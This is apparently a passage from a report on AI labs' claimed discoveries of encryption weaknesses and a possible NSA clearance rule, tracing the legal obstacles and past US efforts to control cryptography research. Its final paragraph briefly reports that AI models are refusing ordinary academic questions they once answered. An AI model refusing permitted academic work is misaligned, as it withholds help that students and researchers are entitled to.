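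The companies have not published their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid.

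VandeHei reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but had told officials they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. A mathematical method is harder to guard than a model's weights, because a researcher may be able to memorise it or explain it in conversation.

A software company can often fix an ordinary bug in days, but replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government networks takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. Until other organisations do the same, anyone who learns a practical way to break the old encryption could use it against them.

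### Who would have to leave the work

If the NSA required an ordinary American clearance, every foreign national, including permanent residents and citizens of Five Eyes countries, would have to stop doing the sensitive research. American citizens without a clearance, whether naturalised or native-born, would have to wait for one.

No lab publishes the number of foreign nationals doing this research. The proposal's effect would depend largely on what the NSA counted as sensitive. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked labs to confine the work to small teams cooperating with the agency. A clearance rule for those teams might affect a few dozen people, but one that covered anyone using AI to study the underlying mathematics could affect many more, including people with no interest in codes.

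A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) would rarely help, because it normally excludes access to intelligence and communications security information, the categories code-breaking results fit best. Senior officials could try to make an exception for one indispensable mathematician, but they could not run a mixed team of citizens and foreign nationals through such exceptions without changing the rules.

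#### The missing legal basis

Officials may classify information about cryptology, but only if the government owns or controls it. A discovery that a lab makes with its own staff and computers normally does not meet that condition, and without classified information there is no basis for requiring the researchers to hold clearances.

The NSA could get around this by bringing the research under a government contract. That might be awkward for Anthropic because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though it has a Top Secret facility clearance. Alternatively, Congress could pass a new law, or officials could create a separate form of vetting that did not depend on classified access and would not have to exclude non-citizens.

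An informal request from the NSA would not allow a lab to hire only citizens for its cryptography team, because the law against citizenship discrimination has no exception for such requests.

#### Teams in London and Zurich

A lab's London team might be able to continue with British clearances under a British government contract if both governments agreed on what the team may see. The briefing for the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, shows that the two governments are already discussing these discoveries.

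A team in Zurich would have a harder time because Switzerland belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO. Even an American citizen with a clearance could not simply continue working there, because American rules forbid contractors to store classified information at foreign sites that the US government does not control. The lab would probably have to move its cleared staff to the United States and give the others different work.

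Moving the research to Zurich might not avoid the rule. The NSA could write it to cover American companies wherever they operate, and export law might restrict what their headquarters could send abroad. A Swiss university or a foreign competitor could still do similar research without American permission.

### Earlier attempts to control private research

#### Nuclear information that is "born secret"

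Congress has solved the ownership problem once, for nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about subjects such as nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The duty of secrecy applies to authors of any nationality, although access to the information normally depends on citizenship.

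In 1979 the government tried to enforce the doctrine against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and published material. A federal judge blocked the article in March. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper published a letter from another amateur containing similar information. The doctrine is still law, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether applying it to private research is constitutional.

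Secrecy also failed to confine uranium enrichment to the United States. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt his machine at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. In 1960 the United States classified centrifuge research, and Zippe returned to Europe. European companies later built enrichment plants based on his design.

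#### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. The orders did not depend on the inventors' citizenship.

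Davida's university protested, and the government lifted his order within about two months. It lifted Nicolai's later that year. The law remains in force, but it would not cover a lab that keeps its code-breaking method secret and never applies for a patent.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked universities to cooperate. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme had no citizenship test, and authors could ignore the agency's advice.

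Some researchers cooperated, but the arrangement faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox. A reviewer passed the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

#### Bernstein's encryption program

In the early 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. When Daniel Bernstein, an American graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the mathematics behind it, the State Department told him he needed permission. His citizenship did not exempt him, because publishing the code online or explaining it to a foreign student could count as an export.

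Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

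The Bernstein case would help a professor who wanted to publish a new attack more than a lab that wanted to keep one secret. Even the professor could still lose, because Bernstein had written a program to protect messages, and a court might be more willing to let the government restrict a working method for breaking other people's encryption.

#### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

President Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) took a more open approach. Officials had worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from universities, but in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open scientific exchange accounted for only a small part of the problem.

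The directive NSDD-189 covers federally funded fundamental research, which is ordinarily published and which export law also exempts. It calls for this work to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and for the government to classify it if national security requires control. Universities can therefore include foreign students in unclassified projects without treating their nationality as a reason for secrecy.

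President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and it does not appear to have been withdrawn. The directive would give the labs little protection because their cryptography research is privately funded and they do not plan to publish the methods. It is more useful to university cryptographers with federal grants, but a president can change it and Congress can override it.

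### How much time could secrecy buy?

Supporters of a clearance rule can argue that defenders need time to replace vulnerable encryption, and that each person who knows how an attack works could leak it. The OpenAI recording case illustrates the risk of leaks, since a hidden device could capture a mathematical idea that a researcher explains in a meeting. Clearances would add background checks, continuing supervision and legal penalties for disclosure.

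The main objection is that other countries can discover the same mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Their discoveries support it, since the two competing labs found weaknesses separately within months.

Earlier discoveries suggest that secrecy can delay rivals for very different lengths of time. GCHQ mathematicians secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and American academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1977. IBM researchers found a powerful code-breaking technique in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli academics, whom an American citizenship rule could not have stopped, published it in about 1990.

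AI will probably shorten these delays, because a foreign lab with a strong enough model can test many ideas quickly. But even a delay of one or two years would help if organisations used it to replace their encryption. Temporary secrecy about a specific attack is therefore much easier to justify than permanent control of a branch of mathematics. Limiting how many people know the attack is also easier to justify than excluding all foreign nationals, since a small team with one trusted Canadian could be safer than a large team of citizens.

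Restrictions could also leave weaknesses undiscovered. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 government proposal for encryption that officials could unlock. Matt Blaze, an independent computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

The NSA's proposed first look raises a different problem. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to use a newly discovered weakness before telling anyone how to fix it. The government has a process for deciding when to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. A requirement to tell NIST at the same time, with a deadline for warning the public, would reduce this risk.

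The greatest harm to universities may be the loss of prospective students. Grubbs expects some of the best young cryptographers to study elsewhere if they cannot use frontier models in the United States. He has no figures yet, but colleagues have told him that models are already refusing ordinary academic questions they would have answered a few weeks earlier. A clearance rule that covered universities would give foreign students another reason to stay away, because they could spend years on a doctorate and still be ineligible for the research they had trained to do.
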